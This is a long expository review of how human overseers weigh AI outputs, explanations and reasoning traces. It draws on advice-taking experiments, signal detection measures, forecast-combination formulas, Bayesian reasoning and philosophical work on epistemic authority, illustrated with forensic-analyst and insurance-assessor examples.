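# How human overseers weigh AI-provided reasoning, and where the weighting goes wrong

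## What does it mean to weigh an AI's reasoning, and how is it measured?

People who oversee AI systems decide whether to approve, reject or act on what a system produces. Many systems now supply material meant to help with that decision, such as an explanation, a confidence figure or the text the model wrote before giving its answer. Research on advice-taking, AI explanations and human oversight is relevant to how much this material influences their decision and whether it should.

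*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) describes a forensic analyst looking for suspects in a case with thousands of digital files. Her software proposes a match, highlights the passages that support it and attaches a high confidence score. She reads the passages, finds them convincing and agrees. Suppose the screen also displays a page of step-by-step reasoning. From her approval alone, nobody can tell whether the match, the passages, the reasoning or the score persuaded her, or whether she would have approved a wrong match just as readily.

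### What a reviewer can weigh

An AI's answer is evidence even without an explanation, and its strength depends on the AI's track record on similar cases. An analyst who knows that nine in ten of the software's matches are correct has good reason to lean toward approval before she reads anything else. But the track record is the same for every match in the batch, so it can't help her find the wrong ones. To find those, she needs information that tends to differ between right and wrong answers.

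The simplest candidate for judging how much weight an AI's reasoning deserves is its stated confidence, given as a number or in words such as "clearly" or "perhaps". Its usefulness depends partly on calibration, which is how closely confidence agrees with the actual frequency of being right. If the AI is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration alone is not enough, because software that gave every match 90% confidence and was right nine times in ten would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures would not help anyone choose between matches.

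The written material comes in several forms. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached the answer, but researchers dispute its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reports what produced the answer. Most users of commercial products never see the trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display what appears to be a reasoning summary, a shortened version of the trace. A model writes an after-the-fact explanation once the answer is fixed, to justify that answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and DeepSeek V3 wrote the explanations, so the explanations could not have been a record of anything R1 did. Such an explanation might still be useful, since a reader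 can sometimes check an argument regardless of who wrote it.

To measure how much weight the reasoning itself carries, an experimenter has to hold the answers constant and vary what accompanies them. Palod and colleagues did this with five groups of 25 people. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's institutes of technology. Depending on the group, the answer appeared alone, with the trace, with a summary, with an explanation arguing that it was correct, or with arguments for and against it. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the material but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. People who can work out the answer have little need of an explanation, so their decisions reveal little about its influence.

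### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists had a way of measuring influence long before there were chatbots. In a judge-advisor experiment the participant, or judge, makes a numerical estimate, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an advisor's estimate and gives a final one. The advisor may be a person, a group or an algorithm, but the last word always belongs to the judge. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets that used this design and the measure that goes with it:

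weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the first estimate is 100, the advice is 200 and the final estimate is 137, the judge has moved 37 of the 100 units toward the advice, and the weight is 0.37. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it outright scores 1. (The figure of 0.37 is also the average that Bailey and colleagues found for advisors described in neutral terms.)

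The formula becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. A judge who starts at 100, hears 102 and settles on 105 gets a weight of 2.5, and if the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined. Researchers therefore trim their data. In a forecasting experiment with AI and human advisors, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excluded rounds with a gap under five units and limited the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1. Trimming is sensible, but limiting the ratios also hides anyone who moved away from the advice or overshot it.

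Average weights can mislead too. A judge who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it completely on the other 30% has the same mean weight, 0.3, as one who moves 30% of the way toward it every time. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Soll and Larrick in which weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1, a sign that people were mixing strategies. In the paper's own experiment, 89 participants estimated the proportion of colored dots on a screen with help from a machine, and they mostly averaged its estimates with their own. The difference matters for oversight because a reviewer who fully accepts three outputs in ten poses a different risk from one who adjusts every estimate a little.

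The more serious limitation is that the weight of advice is calculated without using the correct answer. In the example above, the weight is 0.37 whether the correct value was 200 or 110. The judge should have moved much further if it was 200, but if it was 110, the advice turned an error of 10 into an error of 27.

### Discrimination and acceptance bias

The forensic analyst either approves or doesn't, so these decisions need a different measure. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer's job as signal detection, using a theory of how observers distinguish signals from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, takes the same view of monitoring. It adds that the overseer must first be able to notice the relevant cues, which a poor interface or too little time can prevent.

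The raw data are two acceptance rates: the share of correct outputs that the reviewer accepts (*H*, for "hits") and the share of wrong outputs that she accepts (*F*, for "false acceptances"). Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, which raises *F*, while under-reliance means rejecting correct ones, which lowers *H*.

The theory supposes that each output leaves the reviewer with some impression of how sound it is. Right outputs make a better impression on average, but the two sets overlap, and she accepts whatever clears her threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

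d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer accepts wrong outputs as often as right ones. Acceptance bias is the placing of the threshold, which researchers express as a criterion, c:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c indicates a lean toward accepting, a positive c a lean toward rejecting. Two invented reviewers show how the measures come apart.

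| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right answers (H) | 80% | 90% |
| Accepts wrong answers (F) | 50% | 66% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Acceptance bias (c) | −0.42 | −0.85 |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right half the time | 65% | 62% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right nine times in ten | 77% | 84% |

B tells right answers from wrong ones about as well as A does, and mainly differs in accepting more answers. Suppose B is the same reviewer as A, after the software firm has added an explanation panel. The firm could truthfully report that reviewers accept more of the AI's correct answers than before, even though the panel made the reviewer more likely to approve answers in general and barely improved their judgment.

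Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use a signal detection model to show that a tendency to accept improves accuracy when the AI is better at the task than the person, and can reduce it when the person is better. The model counts every error equally, so an overseer whose job is to stop rare and serious mistakes has reason to set a stricter threshold for accepting than the one derived from the model.

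The rates also depend on which cases are counted, and the choice can make the same people look stubborn or rather compliant. Berger and colleagues reanalyzed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They computed their rates only over cases where the person's own judgment differed from the AI's, and found that people adopted correct advice just 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. But such disagreement arose in only about a third of all cases. If the cases where person and AI agreed from the start are included, and nobody abandons a shared view, as their model assumes, the same averages imply that people ended up with the AI's answer in roughly 82% of the cases where it was right and 55% of those where it was wrong.

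*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own, because reliance cannot be measured when the two match. This is a good argument for counting only disagreements, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does the same. But this method requires a record of the person's initial judgment, and a reviewer who sees the AI's answer as soon as she opens a file has usually not made one. For such reviewers, we can only measure rates over all outputs. These rates cannot separate errors a reviewer would have made anyway from errors the AI led her to make, although a wrong approval does the same damage in both cases.

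### Why trust, agreement and accuracy mislead on their own

Many researchers use a simpler method and ask people how much they trust the system. Trust is an attitude, usually defined as the expectation that an agent will help one reach one's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability, while reliance is the behavior of following the AI when making decisions. The two are often related, but only some of the studies that Love and colleagues cite found a strong relationship. In the interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained about the AI's hallucinations and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI but not how much they trusted it.

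Trust questionnaires still have some value. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, describes a three-item scale whose scores responded to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on it. But a high score can come from a gullible user or from a well-informed user of an excellent system. According to the review, the important questions are whether trust changes with evidence about performance and whether the user's actions fit the risk of the task.

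Agreement rates at least record behavior, but they don't separate the AI's influence from coincidence. In Berger and colleagues' data, people would have agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of cases even if it had had no effect on them. Some researchers count how often people switch their answer after seeing the AI's, which excludes coincidental agreement but treats a switch from right to wrong the same as one from wrong to right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that about half used a better pair of measures. One is the share of cases in which people who began wrong switched to the AI's correct answer, and the other is the share in which people who began right kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

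Accuracy was the most common measure in that review, used in 16 of the 22 studies, but a reviewer's accuracy depends heavily on how good the AI is. In the table, reviewer A is more accurate than reviewer B when the AI is right half the time, but less accurate when it is right 90% of the time. In the second case, someone who approved everything unread would score 90%, higher than either reviewer, while catching no errors.

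Two groups can also be equally accurate but differ in how often they accept answers. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read reasoning traces and people who read arguments for and against each judged 60.4% of answers correctly. The trace readers accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, while the other group accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones. Those rates give a d′ of 0.57 and 0.54, so the two displays differed mainly in how willing they made people to accept an answer. With 25 participants per group and eight answers each, the gap could be partly noise. Even so, an overseer would want to know whether people were accepting 54% or 47% of wrong answers.

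Benk and Miller found a similar pattern with 290 participants, who judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between people with and without AI help. But people who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence before saying the theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation and uncertainty cues (0.34 on the c scale, compared with 0.19 for the recommendation alone). The signal in this study is the theme, not the AI's correctness, so a lower threshold means that people more often report a theme that isn't there. For the forensic analyst, it would mean more false accusations, which her superiors couldn't detect from her overall accuracy.

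A poor accuracy score does not identify its cause. Guo and colleagues describe a common result in which a person with AI help does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Most of the loss often comes from following the AI when it was wrong, even though the result suggests that people followed it too rarely. To separate these causes, they calculate the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did but can choose the best cases for doing so. The gap between that score and the unconstrained ideal is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little, and the gap between that score and the participants' actual score is the loss from poor discrimination between cases. The two losses may call for different remedies. People who misjudge how often the AI is right may only need to be told its accuracy, whereas people who follow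 it in the wrong cases need a better display of the evidence or a stronger reason to study the one they have.

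## How much weight does an AI's reasoning deserve?

To judge whether a reviewer relied on an AI too much or too little, we need a standard for how much weight its output deserved. For numerical estimates, forecasters have had such a standard since the 1960s. For yes-or-no decisions, the rules of probability determine how much weight any piece of evidence deserves, including a persuasive argument. Both standards require facts about the AI's accuracy that the reviewer may not have. Philosophers also disagree about whether she should weigh an expert's verdict against her own reasons at all.

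### The best weight on an estimate

Suppose an insurance assessor puts the cost of repairing a flooded house at $50,000, and an AI puts it at $70,000. Neither guesses too high or too low on average, but both miss. Her errors have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of $10,000, and the AI's have one of $8,000. The weight of advice that makes her average squared error as small as possible is

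w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the reviewer's errors, σ₂ is that of the AI's, and ρ is the correlation between them, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion. The formula comes from a 1969 article by Bates and Granger on combining two forecasts, and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, gives the version for any number of forecasts.

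If the errors are unrelated, the best weight is 100/164, or 0.61, and the assessor should settle on about $62,200. Her typical error falls to about $6,200, which is better than she or the AI could do alone.

Suppose instead that she and the AI worked from the same surveyor's report, so that a mistake in the report misleads both, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The best weight for the AI's estimate rises to 60/84, or 0.71, even though that estimate is less independent of hers. The AI is still the more accurate of the two, and her estimate is now less useful for correcting it because it tends to be wrong in the same direction. Combining the estimates also helps less. The typical error is about $7,600, only slightly better than the $8,000 she would get by copying the AI. If she were the more accurate one, the correlation would move the best weight toward her estimate instead.

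At a correlation of 0.8 the weight reaches 1, and she should adopt the AI's figure. Her error is then the AI's error plus some unrelated error of her own, so her estimate adds no useful information to the AI's. If she has private knowledge, such as having visited the house and seen damage that the surveyor missed, her errors will be smaller and less like the AI's. Both changes reduce the weight the AI deserves, as long as it remains more accurate than she is.

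In practice the assessor would have to estimate these quantities from past cases, and forecasters have found that estimated weights often do badly. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes this as the forecast combination puzzle, in which simple combinations, such as a plain average, keep outperforming sophisticated ones. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that two sets of weights must differ a great deal before the difference in accuracy means much. In the flooded house example, if the errors are unrelated, giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5 instead of the best weight, 0.61, leads to a typical error of $6,400, which is only about $200 worse. An assessor who ignores the AI has a typical error of $10,000.

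The formula also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. According to *Forecast combinations*, the best weights change considerably when one kind of error is worse than the other, as it might be for an insurer that has to keep enough money in reserve.

The AI's reasoning matters here because it may show that a case is not typical. Suppose the assessor reads that the AI had to guess the floor area, and suppose estimates based on such guesses are off by about $20,000. If the AI's errors are unrelated to hers, the best weight for its estimate drops from 0.61 to 0.20. If the reasoning is clear and confident but gives her no information about the likely size of the error, the weight should stay at 0.61.

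### What a persuasive argument is worth

The forensic analyst has to approve or reject a match, so she needs a probability instead of an average. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, is simplest in odds:

odds after = odds before × P(sound-looking argument | right) / P(sound-looking argument | wrong)

Suppose the software is right about 80% of its matches, so the odds that a match is right are 4 to 1 before the analyst reads the argument for it. Suppose also that 90% of right matches and 60% of wrong ones come with an argument in which she finds no fault. When she reads such an argument, the odds are multiplied by 90/60, or 1.5. They become 6 to 1, and the probability that the match is right rises to 86%. If 85% of wrong matches come with such an argument, the ratio is only 1.06 and the probability rises to 81%.

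We can check the result by counting cases in a batch of 1,000 matches. Of the 800 right matches, 720 have sound-looking arguments. Of the 200 wrong matches, either 120 or 170 do. The analyst is therefore looking at one of either 840 or 890 sound-looking arguments, 720 of which are for right matches.

The argument on her screen could be word for word the same in both cases, and she could find it equally convincing. The two cases differ in how often the software argues well for a wrong match, which she can't learn by reading one argument more carefully. For the trace readers in Palod and colleagues' experiment, the two acceptance rates (75% and 54%) give a ratio of about 1.4. If reviewers did equally well with software that was right 80% of the time, their acceptance would raise the probability that it was right from 80% to about 85%.

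A flawed argument can be more informative than a sound one. With the 90% and 60% figures, the software gives flawed arguments for 10% of right matches and 40% of wrong ones, so finding a flaw cuts the probability that the match is right from 80% to 50%. With the 90% and 85% figures, the probability falls only to 73%, because flawed arguments are nearly as common for right matches (10%) as for wrong ones (15%).

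The analyst can improve these ratios by checking. Suppose she opens the files cited in the argument and checks whether the citations are accurate. If the arguments pass this test for 90% of right matches but only 20% of wrong ones, a pass raises the probability that the match is right from 80% to 95%. The argument has helped her because she could use its citations to find what to check. But if she approves any match above 50%, she would have approved this one at 80% anyway, so only a failed check can change her decision.

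### Counting the same evidence twice

An analyst who treats a match, a sound-looking argument and a high confidence score as three separate reasons to approve may be counting the same evidence more than once. The 80% starting figure already includes the fact that the software proposed the match. Suppose a high confidence score, taken alone, also has a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the two ratios would bring the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, but this is valid only if the score is unrelated to the quality of the argument both among right matches and among wrong ones. If the software gives a high score whenever it has produced a sound-looking argument, the score adds no information and the probability stays at 86%.

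Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, works out the same problem for human testimony. When two people, X and Y, both assert a claim, the value of their agreement is the product of two ratios:

[P(X asserts it | true) / P(X asserts it | false)] × [P(Y agrees with X | true) / P(Y agrees with X | false)]

If X is a guru and Y a devoted follower, Y agrees whether X is right or wrong. The second ratio is then 1, and a thousand such followers add no evidence beyond X's own opinion. The same is true of a follower who accepts 40% of X's true claims and 40% of the false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y would have caught some of X's mistakes, either by reaching the conclusion separately or by examining X's reasons critically.

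In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra is correct when the second ratio is 1, so the dispute is about when that holds. For example, a follower who picked his guru for a good record gives an outsider some evidence about the guru. In practice, the analyst needs to know whether a second AI that endorses the match would have rejected it if the match were wrong. A copy of the same model with the same files may share most of the original's mistakes.

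If an overseer reads the passages the software highlighted before forming her own opinion, she will probably agree with the software. She may then count that agreement as independent confirmation, even though the highlights may have shaped her opinion.

### Should an expert's verdict replace one's own reasons?

Some philosophers think we should defer to an expert instead of weighing the expert's belief along with our other reasons. Joseph Raz developed this idea, called preemption, for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* extended it to belief. On this view, an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons" instead of joining them. She compares this to a driver at a red light, who doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry or the cost of a ticket. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) adds that the replaced reasons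 still support other beliefs, and that the authority's belief replaces them only on questions where I judge the authority more likely than I am to reach the truth.

The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Raz made it in a passage that Lackey (2018) quotes and then criticizes in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose the software is right about 90 files in 100 and the analyst, working alone, is right about 70, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree about 34 files, and the software is right about 27 of those. If she always follows it, she gets 90 files right. If she gives it extra weight but still overrules it in half the disagreements, chosen no better than at random, she gets 80 right.

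Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which people and rats predict which of two lights will flash. If the green light flashes 75% of the time, rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about 75% of the trials, and if their choices are otherwise random, they are right only 62.5% of the time.

Lackey replies that people could match the rats without replacing any of their reasons, by treating the expert's view as evidence strong enough to outweigh everything else. She also points out that always following the expert is a worse policy than following the expert except when one knows the expert is wrong. If the analyst overrules the software on six files and is right about five of them, she gets 94 right, more than the software does. Raz's passage doesn't rule this out, because it assumes there is "no other relevant information available".

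A reviewer may have information that the software lacks. Suppose the software attributes a threatening message to a suspect, but the analyst knows from a custody record, which the software can't access, that the suspect's phone was in a police evidence room when someone sent the message. If the software's verdict replaced her reasons, she would have to approve the match. Zagzebski answers this kind of case in a passage that Lackey also quotes, saying that if a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. *Preemptive Authority* describes a trusted expert who predicts that it will rain millstones, and notes that most philosophers think it rational not to believe the prediction. Similarly, the analyst could stop treating the software as an authority on this file.

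But she can only see that something is wrong by comparing the verdict with what she already knows, which Lackey argues is a form of weighing. The objection is especially strong for oversight. Lackey observes that jurors would be largely superfluous if they had to treat expert witnesses as authorities, and the same is true of an overseer who replaces her own judgment with the verdict she is supposed to review.

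Preemption is easier to justify when private knowledge is weak. Suppose the custody record is 50 times as likely to turn up if the match is wrong as if it is right. The record then lowers the probability of a correct match from 80% to 7%, and she should reject the match. A detective's hunch that the suspect isn't the type might be only 1.2 times as likely if the match is wrong, which lowers the probability to 77%. If she overrates the hunch and treats it as five times as likely, she gets 44% and rejects a match that is probably right. Someone who often makes this mistake would do better to ignore hunches. So preemption may be a useful rule for people who weigh evidence badly, even though it discards evidence that a better judge could use.

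Replacing one's own reasons with an authority's can also discard evidence when the two sides agree. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) finds the results especially problematic in such cases. Suppose the analyst's own examination makes her 90% sure of a match. She then learns that the software, which identifies matches and non-matches correctly 80% of the time, has independently reached the same conclusion. Adding this evidence to her own makes her 97% sure. Replacing her reasons would leave her only as sure as the software's record warrants, which is less sure than she was before. But if the software relied on the same passages for the same reasons, treating its verdict as independent evidence would make her overconfident. In an earlier article, *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Lackey argues that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their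 own nor always replace their own with the authority's.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies the total evidence view, the main alternative to preemption, to AI. On this view, a user should treat a reliable system's output as a contributory reason, combine it with her own reasons, and keep assessing how reliable the system is. This suits a reviewer with private knowledge much better than preemption does, but it is harder to follow, because she has to judge how strong her own evidence is and how much of it the AI has already used.

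Lackey also gives a reason to want an expert's reasoning even when the verdict is reliable. In her example, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, knowing only that a competent colleague said so. The diagnosis is right, but she can't answer his questions about it. An analyst who approved a match only because the software reported it would likewise be unable to answer a defense lawyer's questions.

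### Judging an argument one cannot check

The analyst can open the files that the software cites, but other reviewers receive arguments they can't assess. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that a layperson in this position can still believe rationally. She needs good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons, but she doesn't need to understand the expert's reasons. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. He concludes that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself.

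Hardwig argues that a layperson's trust in an expert depends on good reasons to believe that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry. An AI's reasoning trace supports that belief only to the extent that it accurately reflects how the AI reached its answer, and an after-the-fact explanation doesn't support it at all.

Hardwig accepts that a layperson may raise a devastating objection, but says only someone with the expert's competence can judge whether it is one. This is a poor rule for an overseer. Under it, the analyst would type the custody record into the software and accept its reply, which would leave the final decision with the system under review. Hardwig also allows laypeople to reject an expert's view on grounds of bias or bad faith, and he thinks such grounds matter more to them than to the expert's peers, who can test the arguments directly. To illustrate why these grounds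 matter, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. For an AI, a comparable question is whether its developer trained it to be right or to convince people.

Goldman thinks Hardwig underestimates what a novice can find out. He asks how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree, and considers five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and the agreement of other experts. The arguments can justify a belief directly, if the novice has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. This is difficult because many premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning only specialists can tell whether they are true. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the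 Novice/Expert Problem* calls it "extremely unpromising" for a novice to settle such questions for herself.

Arguments can also justify a belief indirectly, through the way an expert performs in a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the novice has some evidence about which of them knows more, even though she can't assess the answers. Goldman is much more cautious about speed and smoothness, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have both without knowing more. His caution applies to AI as well, because language models can write fluently in support of wrong answers, and a reviewer who consults a single AI doesn't see it answer an opponent. Lackey is more optimistic about such signs, and suggests that people who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell which one explains things more clearly or listens better. By the Bayesian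 standard, clarity deserves weight only if right answers are explained more clearly than wrong ones.

Goldman's novice has no opinions of her own that she can use, so the analyst with the custody record is not a novice in his sense. The software's method of comparing writing styles may be esoteric to her, but she can understand the date of the message, which is enough to undermine the argument. A reviewer who can't follow most of a trace may still be able to test a few of its steps against what she knows.

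Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and he explains how she can use them in a field she doesn't understand. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. A novice can therefore learn who tends to be right by waiting for the answers. An organization could do this with an AI's arguments as well as its verdicts, by recording whether its reviewers found each argument sound and then how each case turned out. That would supply the two percentages that Bayes' rule requires. It would work for repair costs, which the insurer learns when the bill arrives, but less well for forensic matches, because a mistaken match may never be discovered.

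## How much weight do people give to advice from humans and machines?

In most advice experiments, people move toward the advice but stay closer to their own first estimate than they should, a habit psychologists call egocentric discounting. But people in these experiments have nearly always made their own estimate before seeing the advice, and the averages combine many cases where people rejected the advice outright with some where they accepted it completely. The finding therefore doesn't establish that overseers are more likely to use an AI too little than too much.

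### Staying close to one's own estimate

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates to date 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. For each event, the students then saw another student's estimate, which a computer had drawn at random from a pool of 50, and could revise their own. They earned a bonus for each final estimate with a smaller than average error. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully, and 28 of the 30 participants averaged less than 0.5. Yet their own initial estimates were less accurate than the advice, off by 56 years on average compared with 50. Using the correct dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weight for each answer would have averaged 0.44.

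Discounting the advice made their estimates only slightly less accurate. The advice still reduced their average error from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it by only another 3 to 6%. As with combined forecasts, using a second opinion at all matters more than weighting it exactly right.

Yaniv's result agrees with an earlier one in *Taking Advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997), where participants moved about 20 to 30% of the way toward an advisor's estimates. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help outright. They also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as a wish to share responsibility. An overseer with the same habit would rely on an AI most when the stakes were highest, even if it was no more accurate in those cases.

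The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues combines 346 results from its 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way toward the advice. They moved 32% when the experimenter's description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The difference between 32% and 37% was not statistically significant, so people treated an unknown advisor much like a poor one. The true figures may be lower, because studies that found little influence seem to be missing from the literature. Correcting for this lowers the figures for the three descriptions to 29%, 36% and 41%.

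After Bailey and colleagues accounted for other factors, only the description of the advisor predicted how much weight people gave the advice overall. Understandably, the accuracy of the advice did not predict it, since most participants had no way to check, so a flattering label can make bad advice more influential. When the description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as sales forecasts.

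### What the average hides

Yaniv's average of 0.27 conceals a mix of strategies. The weight was 0.7 or more in 22% of the answers and 0.3 or less in 58%. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, model this as a decision in two stages. A person first chooses whether to decline the advice, adopt it outright or compromise. Only those who compromise then decide how far to move. The average weight is therefore

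average weight = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight when compromising

Suppose one group adopts advice completely 10% of the time and compromises 60% of the time, giving the advice an average weight of 0.45 when it compromises. Its overall average weight is 0.10 + 0.27, or 0.37. A second group adopts advice completely 25% of the time and compromises 25% of the time, with an average weight of 0.48 when it compromises, which also averages 0.37 overall. But when the advice is badly wrong, people in the second group are two and a half times as likely to take on the whole error.

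In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied this kind of model to more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the studies varied widely, and in some of them people declined advice more often than they compromised. Refusals lower the average weight given to advice a good deal, but they don't fully explain it. In Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis of an experiment on distances between European capitals, people who compromised also favored their own estimates.

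Separating the two stages can show where a difference in average weight comes from. In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Chinese participants gave advice more weight than German participants did because they more often averaged it with their own judgment.

The weight of advice also doesn't measure changes in confidence. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* distinguishes a person's best guess from the probabilities she assigns to all the possible answers. Advice can change those probabilities without changing the guess. Suppose the insurance assessor and the AI both estimate the repair at $50,000. Her estimate stays the same, but she will probably feel surer of it. If both of them relied on the same surveyor's report, much of that extra confidence is unjustified.

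### Why people discount advice

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimates but see only the advisor's number. He points out that participants with more accurate first estimates gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the rest, presumably because they could recall more facts in support of their own answers. This is weak evidence on its own, since people who know more ought to give advice less weight anyway.

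Another of his experiments is more convincing. The computer created advice by adding a fixed number of years to the participant's first estimate or subtracting it, so that half the advice pointed toward the correct date and half away from it. The more knowledgeable participants gave an average weight of 0.31 to advice in the right direction and 0.23 to advice in the wrong direction. The others gave 0.37 and 0.32. Nothing on the screen distinguished good advice from bad, so participants must have compared it with something they remembered. But the differences were small, and this kind of advice barely improved anyone's accuracy.

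If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, a reasoning trace should increase the weight they give to an AI's answer. Unless they can tell good reasons from bad, they would give more weight to wrong answers as well as right ones. But researchers haven't settled whether people discount advice because they can't see the reasons. Bailey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Trouche and colleagues as evidence against this explanation.

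Overconfidence is a simpler explanation. People may give their own estimates too much weight because they overrate the accuracy of those estimates. Yaniv accepts that his participants overrated their knowledge, but he doubts that a general tendency toward self-flattery explains why they discounted advice, because they gave it more weight when they knew less and when the advice was better. This pattern doesn't rule out overconfidence, since people can know which subjects they are weak in and still overrate themselves in all of them. In a later study by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), people who saw others' estimates without first forming their own were more accurate but less confident than those who had formed one, which suggests that forming an opinion adds more to confidence than to accuracy.

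People may also discount advice out of sensible caution. Advisors outside the laboratory can be careless or dishonest, and a contributor to the online discussion *Decision-making for a social world* argues that evolution would therefore favor some bias toward one's own beliefs. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, describes evolutionary models in which the best way to use advice depends partly on whether the advisor is trying to help. Caution would explain why people treat an unknown advisor much like a poor one. Such caution would be a mistake in Yaniv's experiments, where the advisors were other students with no reason to mislead, but people may bring the habit into the laboratory.

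These explanations can all be true, but each suggests a different way to correct under-reliance on an AI. Showing the AI's reasons would help people who discount advice because they can't see what supports it. Overconfident reviewers would need to see their own error rates. Cautious reviewers would need evidence that the AI is reliable and that its developer isn't using it to steer them.

### When the advisor is a machine

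Two well-known papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let participants tie their pay to the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

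Differences in design could explain this. Dietvorst and colleagues showed some participants the algorithm's errors and then asked for an all-or-nothing choice. Logg and colleagues mostly used the judge-advisor design, which lets people move partway toward the advice, and didn't show them the algorithm's mistakes first. In one of their experiments, the preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own, instead of another person's. In a 2018 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

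People lose faith in human advisors after errors too. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people form opinions of advisors quickly and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. "Aversion" and "appreciation" are therefore better understood as responses to particular conditions than as fixed attitudes toward machines. The research on both also dates from a time when few people had used a conversational AI.

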